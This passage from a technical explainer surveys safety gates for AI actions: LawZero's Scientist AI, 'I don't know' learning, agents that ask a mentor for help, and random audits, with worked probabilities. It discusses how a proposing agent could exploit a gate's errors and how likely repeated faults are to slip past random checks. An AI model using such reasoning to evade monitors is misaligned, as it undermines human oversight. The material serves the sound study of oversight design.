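Bengio and colleagues leave several practical problems open. Finding all the hypotheses above the cut-off is much harder than approximating the posterior. A learned approximation will also contain errors, and the agent that proposes actions may learn to exploit them.

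Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing this kind of gate. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates how probable statements are, given other statements. A gate would use it to estimate whether a proposed action will cause harm, and reject the action if harm is likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues formally that such a system would be accurate and safe, and includes a safety bound. LawZero argues that the honesty that makes the predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. This addresses the risk that the predictor deliberately understates harm, but an honest predictor can still underestimate harm if it has never considered the true hypothesis.

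### Answering "I don't know"

A gate can also call the checker whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, rather than averaging over them. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version of this for learning algorithms. An adversary chooses the inputs, and the algorithm must either answer within a set tolerance or reply "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it receives the right answer, possibly with noise. A single answer outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" replies must be limited.

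If the set of hypotheses is finite and the answers are free of noise, the algorithm can keep every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It answers when they all agree and returns "I don't know" when they don't. The correct answer it then receives eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $H$ hypotheses it returns "I don't know" at most $H-1$ times.

In their example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 "I don't know" replies, even though 1,024 groups could turn up.

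The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the true hypothesis is in the set. The algorithm can also reply "I don't know" too often to be practical. For rules of the form "all of these conditions must hold", chosen from $n$ yes-or-no conditions, an algorithm that is allowed mistakes needs to make at most $n+1$. An algorithm that is allowed none can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "I don't know" replies, which is about a million for 40 conditions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the cases in between, where allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of "I don't know" replies.

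### Imitating a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a similar idea to an agent that learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a human expert. It never gets to restart after a mistake. At each step it works like this:

1. The agent updates its posterior over models of the demonstrator and keeps the plausible ones, using the same α rule as the second harm bound.
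2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
3. It chooses among the actions with those probabilities, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each. The agent takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%, and asks for help with probability 20%.

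If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, the expected sum of its cubes has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Requests must therefore become rarer, but they never have to stop. An agent that asks with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies any limit above 2.7, yet makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and keeps asking after that.

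Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event unlikely enough under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the agent. The proof requires the true model to stay among the plausible ones, which happens with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, and the environment's response not to depend on who chose the action. But the bound is very weak. With two actions, a prior weight $w$ of 1% and an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, it doesn't limit the probability of an event in the first 1,000 steps unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about 1 in $10^{730{,}000}$.

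A toy example gave much better results. An agent had to learn how a travel adviser chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever left. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubes in this case is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so it is little help in predicting how often such an agent would ask in practice. However, the agent's starting set included the adviser's true model, and real people rarely fit any of an agent's models exactly.

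### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the posterior with a measure of distance. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent can ask a mentor what to do. They want the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

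They first prove that this is impossible in general. For example, a line could be divided into 10,000 sections, with a coin toss deciding which action is safe in each. The wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million steps, it will make about 450,000 wrong choices and have roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

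The aim is achievable under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn (for some classes, the inputs also mustn't be too concentrated). And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, which the paper calls local generalisation. The agent then mostly follows a learned policy, but asks for help if it has no nearby example of the mentor choosing the action it is about to take. Asking for help in these cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while learning keeps down the number of mistakes.

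Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone. The number of requests over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent would ask on 3% of a million steps with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. The paper itself calls this growth "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. It suggests that starting with existing data could reduce the number of requests considerably.

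The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, and a network that has discarded an important detail can't do that. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act in unfamiliar situations. Its guarantee also weakens rapidly as the number of features grows. When there is a mentor (here, the checker), the agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so the mentor's mistakes carry over.

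### Checks that ignore the surrogate

The agents in both papers with a mentor also ask at random on some steps, however familiar the situation. A gate can do the same by sending a random share $p$ of the outputs it would accept to the checker. With a perfect checker, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share checked | 1 bad output | 5 bad outputs | 20 bad outputs | 100 bad outputs |
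|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

These figures don't depend on the surrogate's accuracy, its prior or its uncertainty. A contractor who knows exactly how the gate works can't make a check less likely, provided the random draw happens after the contractor submits the output. An imperfect checker lowers the figures. If it recognises only 80% of bad outputs, checking 5% of outputs is equivalent to checking 4% with a perfect checker, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 bad outputs falls to 56%.

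Random checks also supply the missing labels for accepted inputs. Suppose a gate accepts 8,000 of 10,000 outputs, and an engineer finds six errors in a random sample of 400 accepted outputs. Each checked output represents 20 accepted ones, so the estimate is 120 misses, or 1.2% of all 10,000 outputs. With so few errors found, the 95% interval is wide, from about 45 to 260 misses.

The estimate is right on average, because each miss has a 5% chance of being in the sample and counts as 20 misses if it is. Plaut and colleagues use the same weighting in one of their proofs. The weighting works because the decision to check doesn't depend on whether the output is right.

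The sample needed depends on the precision required. To estimate a rate to within ε with probability $1-\delta$, Li, Littman and Walsh give a sufficient number of independent checks:

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, estimating the error rate to within five percentage points takes 738 random checks, and estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400. The formula covers any error rate, so fewer checks are enough when errors are rare.

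Random checks make it risky to try to get repeated faults past the gate. If 5% of outputs are checked, a plan that needs 100 undetected faults has a 0.6% chance of success. A single attempt succeeds 95% of the time, so the penalty for being caught must be more than 19 times the gain from success to make the attempt not worthwhile. This deters only people who care about the penalty. If an accidental fault keeps recurring, the checks alert engineers to it after an average of 19 bad outputs have gone through.

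The checks themselves remove few errors. In the earlier example, the gate missed three errors per 100 inputs, and checking 5% of the accepted answers would reduce that to 2.85.

Random checks are therefore a poor defence against a single irreversible harm. If an agent tries once to delete the only copy of a database, checking a random 5% of actions stops it one time in 20. Checking after the deletion would still improve the estimate of the miss rate, but it wouldn't restore the data. For such actions $p$ has to be 100%, and the check has to come before the action.

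Checking every irreversible action is practical if such actions are rare and easy to recognise, for example if the operating system blocks every permanent deletion until a person approves it. If a surrogate decides which actions are irreversible, it becomes another gate that can miss some of them. Random checks can measure how often it mislabels actions, but the first mislabelled deletion would still have a 95% chance of going through.
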